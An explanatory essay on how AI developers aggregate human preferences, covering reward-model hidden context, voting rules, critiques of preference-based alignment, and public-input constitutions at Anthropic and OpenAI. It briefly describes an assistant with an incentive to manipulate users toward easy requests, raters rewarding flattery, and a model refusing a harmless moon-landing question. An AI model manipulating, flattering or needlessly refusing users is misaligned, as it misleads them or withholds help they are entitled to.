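Suppose half the raters want a chatbot to be blunt about bad news and the other half want it to be gentle. Each rater always chooses their favourite style, so each style wins half the comparisons and the reward gap is 0, although no rater thinks the styles are equally good. If 60% of the raters want bluntness, the gap becomes 0.41, which suggests a mild preference for bluntness even though every rater has a strong preference for one style or the other. Training the chatbot on these scores would give everyone blunt answers, including the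 40% who want gentle ones.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but isn't available to the reward model, such as which group a rater belongs to. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for their studies.

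Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paragraph about the grants lowers each well-off student's well-being by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 10. If 80% of students are well off, the paragraph raises average well-being by 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of raters choose the answer without the paragraph, so that answer's reward is higher by about 1.39.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average well-being from comparisons alone. For example, if the paragraph gave low-income students only 2 units, it would do harm on average (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4), but every rater would make the same choices as before. An algorithm that receives only those choices can't distinguish the two cases.

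Pooling is less harmful when raters differ only by random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the errors affect all answers alike, the rewards rank answers by their average value. That assumption is reasonable for careless clicks but not for the effects of income. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences is risky because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

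Hidden context can also come from the instructions raters are given. In one public dataset, raters compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues used it to build several reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model built from helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25% for the model built from both kinds of rating and 4% for the model built from harmlessness ratings. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary requests.

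They then built a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the figure to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary requests fell only from 68% to 66%. A developer can therefore make a chatbot safer by recording disagreement, even without knowing its cause.

### Choosing a voting rule

When raters want different things, a reward model in effect aggregates their votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if developers collect enough comparisons and compare every pair of answers equally often, the rewards rank the answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer more points the higher each voter ranks it. Few developers chose this rule deliberately, since it follows from the standard way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model.

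An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the rule matters. Twenty-three people rank three options, which could be three answers from a chatbot:

| Number of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rule breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A's win over B, and B wins. A reward model would score C highest, although 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C.

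The result of a Borda count also depends on which other answers are available. Suppose developers add a near copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original. With four answers, a first place is worth three points, and B now wins with 47 points to C's 35, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Conitzer and colleagues consider this defect important for chatbots, which may often produce nearly identical answers.

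They want developers to choose a voting rule openly. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same answers, and developers combine the rankings using a stated rule before building a reward model. In another, developers predict how each kind of person would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a sample that represents everyone affected. The college chatbot's developers could then count low-income students in proportion to their numbers, even if few of those students are customers.

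Those students would still lose a vote if they were only 20% of the population. Averaging numerical ratings would let their stronger need count, but it would also reward exaggeration. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By giving it 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median would stay at 6 whatever rating she gave, but it would not reflect how badly some students need to hear about the grants. A developer can use social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, to learn what each rule does. Which rule is fair is a moral question, as it was for health services choosing between the mean and the majority.

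A developer can sometimes avoid choosing a single winner. A chatbot could list the three most representative answers, or different communities could have their own systems. Conitzer and colleagues note that separate systems aren't always possible, for instance if a government needs a single system that applies to all its citizens.

### The case against preferences

Anyone who uses a better voting rule still assumes that preferences are the right thing to combine. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. They searched for papers that cite four influential works on training chatbots and other AI systems with human feedback, so their sample probably overstates how much the field relies on preferences.

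Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and identify four theses behind it:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
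3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

They object to the description of how people act, arguing that people make systematic mistakes and that some values have no common scale. A woman choosing between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician may prefer neither career without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher salary for nurses would settle the matter, but it wouldn't. A reward model can't represent her attitude because it has to score one career higher or both the same. People also form preferences for reasons, which a utility function leaves out.

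Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires anyone to maximise expected utility. They add that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, since even malicious ones can satisfy all its axioms.

Serving one user's preferences is difficult because they change, and an AI system can help change them. If developers reward an assistant for satisfying its user across many tasks, it has an incentive to persuade the user to ask for things that are easy to provide.

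Combining many people's preferences can leave out claims that matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that produces copyrighted stories. Their answers may be good evidence of what users would enjoy, but they don't settle what the chatbot owes the stories' authors. If raters don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a reward model trained on their ratings won't detect those tropes either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also fear that trying to build one AI system to serve humanity's combined preferences would concentrate immense power, and that the system's creators would probably impose their own values.

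They propose instead that AI systems meet standards suited to their roles, and that everyone affected help negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant would admit when it is unsure what its user wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to harm other people. Ideally, the standards could be justified to each person affected on grounds they couldn't reasonably reject, which is Scanlon's test.

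On their view, developers who use human feedback already do something like this. They typically ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like to receive. A rater who wants to learn to pick locks may still judge that a refusal is less harmful. Her choice is a judgement about whether an answer meets a standard, and 0.85 is a forecast of such judgements.

This describes the instructions well, but raters may not follow them closely. If they call an answer helpful because it flatters them, their ratings measure what they enjoy, regardless of what they were asked to judge.

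### What preferentists can reply

Preferentists can accept many of these objections and respond by refining the preferences they use. An AI system could aim at informed preferences, and it could account for the fact that people care about each other and want different things in different situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such refinements as partial solutions.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the refinements take their standards from outside the theory of preferences, as any attempt to launder preferences must. They are right, but role standards also come from outside that theory, since someone has to decide what a good assistant does. The need for moral judgement therefore doesn't favour role standards over refined preferences.

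Harsanyi's theorem provides a more serious reply. It implies that a system that follows agreed standards instead of maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities must either break an axiom of expected utility or sometimes go against what everyone wants. Suppose a standard forbids a chatbot to state drug doses. In some cases, a patient, her doctor and the chatbot's developer might all be better off if it stated one.

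Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that an AI system needn't satisfy the axioms. A more intuitive defence is that people often want a predictable rule even though it occasionally gives a bad result. The rule about doses may prevent many errors that nobody could identify in advance. But this defence appeals to the rule's benefits to people, so a preferentist could accept it too.

A preferentist can also say that agreeing to a standard expresses a preference for living with AI systems that follow it. This seems correct, and it narrows the dispute to which preferences developers should ask about. "Which answer do you like?" and "Which rule should the chatbot follow when people disagree?" are both questions about preferences, but only replies to the second come close to consent.

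If people don't agree on any standard, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use standards that people would agree to if they negotiated, or let each group run its own system where this does little harm to others. A developer who relies on hypothetical agreement is making a moral argument on other people's behalf and should present it as one.

### Who should be counted?

In early research, developers hired raters through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk. Raters can learn detailed instructions and compare thousands of answers, so they are useful for judging whether an answer meets a standard. But developers did not select them to represent the public, so their ratings are weak evidence of what other people accept.

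A company that wants to predict what its customers will choose should ask its users. But users are a poor group to ask if an AI system mainly affects other people. When landlords use AI to screen applicants, for instance, the applicants bear the consequences. A representative sample of citizens would include both landlords and applicants, and it suits a system that one government runs. It is less suitable for a chatbot used in many countries, because a sample from one country can't show what people in the others accept.

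Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone a system will affect, including small children and animals, for whom someone else would have to speak. Developers can't question everyone, so the researchers suggest drawing a representative sample or letting people elect representatives.

Even if developers consult the right people, counting everyone equally may be a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the groups that a harm affects most, partly because those groups know more about it. When raters disagree seriously, developers might even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. The argument from knowledge is persuasive for recognising slurs, but less so for deciding how freely a chatbot should discuss politics, because the consequences affect everyone and no group is expert in them.

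Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that participation puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values. Communities without the time or organisations to do this may end up with AI systems that serve them worse, which could widen existing inequalities.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, replaces many of the raters' judgements with a list of written principles, called a constitution. An AI model uses the principles to criticise and compare answers, and Anthropic trains the chatbot on those comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

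In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write a constitution for an AI chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. They invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

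Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and suggestions the method couldn't implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the organisers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

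score = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If one group contains two-thirds of the participants, a statement supported by 95% of that group and 40% of the other scores only 0.38, although about 77% of all participants agree with it. The formula therefore protects a minority that votes differently from everyone else on many issues, but not a small minority whose members are spread across both groups. For this reason, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule.

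The organisers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on being easy to understand and use, including for people with disabilities.

The team trained two versions of a language model that differed only in their constitutions. The two versions scored almost the same on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The version with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. When the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, this version explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

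On questions from opinion surveys, the version with the public's constitution gave answers less like those of Americans at every point on the political spectrum, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't share their politics. Anyone who measured alignment by how closely a chatbot's opinions match the public's, as some researchers do with answers to the Moral Machine, would count this as a failure.

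The votes are best read as moral judgements about how a chatbot should behave. They also come closer to acceptance than most survey data, because participants knew they were choosing rules. However, they voted on separate statements, not on the finished constitution. Nobody asked them what the chatbot should do when two principles conflict, so the team left such trade-offs to the model. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed its principles, so agreement with a rule doesn't show that the public would accept the chatbot's behaviour.

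### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

The participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each considered between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

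The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The ranking model may have agreed with participants partly because OpenAI had already trained it on human preference data. A different model might have interpreted the same rules differently.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals for new rules. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. The immediate result was a set of changes for the next version of the Model Spec, not a newly trained chatbot. Public input was also less likely to change the document's highest-ranking rules.

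The rankings are best read as predictions of which answers similar people would choose. The written explanations contain moral judgements, but participants considered each request in isolation. Someone might rank an erotic story first without thinking about how a rule allowing such stories would affect children. OpenAI had good reason to consider such risks before changing its rules, but doing so meant the final rules reflected its own judgement as well as the public's.

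OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked participants whether they supported the proposals, so the exercise gives little evidence of acceptance. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. But OpenAI can adopt or reject the survey's results, so "control" is too strong a word.

### Asking for values and reasons

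Rankings don't show why people disagree, so OpenAI had also asked the participants what a good answer should do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. For each request, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After the researchers removed unusable responses, about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained.

Some of the criteria conflict. One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to know how to legally avoid hiring them. The criteria for this request included both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The researchers also produced a shorter list for each request, usually of four highly rated, compatible criteria. The short list for the manager's request includes warning him about the law and challenging the stereotype, but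 neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the biases of the participants' dominant views.

To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that met more of the important criteria in slightly more than 60% of comparisons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The criteria predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it in about three-quarters of the pairs. The short lists predicted rankings about as well as the full ones.

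This test treats the criteria as forecasts, although they are more interesting as moral judgements. Their advantage over a reward of 0.85 is that other people can read them and object. For example, if someone objects to the criterion that a chatbot should tell parents to express unconditional love for a gay child, developers can remove it and see whether the models' ranking changes. But removing it needs a moral justification, which the ratings can't provide.

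Other researchers try to find the values behind people's opinions. *OpenAI x DFT* reports on an OpenAI-funded trial in which 500 people, sampled to represent the United States, considered divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about abortion. The organisers compiled the participants' values into a "moral graph" designed to identify the wisest ones, so its output is meant to be a moral judgement.

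Edelman had earlier proposed interviewing people about what they pay attention to when they choose. One person might speak carefully at work because her boss fires anyone who doesn't, and honestly with friends because she thinks honesty is part of friendship. To tell the two apart, an interviewer could ask whether she would gladly let a clone do each for her. She would probably delegate the careful speech but not the honesty, and Edelman counts only the honesty as one of her values.

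In their 2025 paper, Edelman and colleagues develop this into "thick models of value", which would record what people care about, why they care about it and how their values fit together. They think written constitutions are too loose, because a principle can be little more than a slogan and AI systems may misapply it in new situations. For example, an AI moderator might ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. A thick model might record that the rule exists to protect people's dignity, which would help the moderator recognise the exception.

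Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Constitutions and lists of criteria are cruder, but developers have already used them to train and compare chatbots. Interviews would also favour people who can explain their values well.
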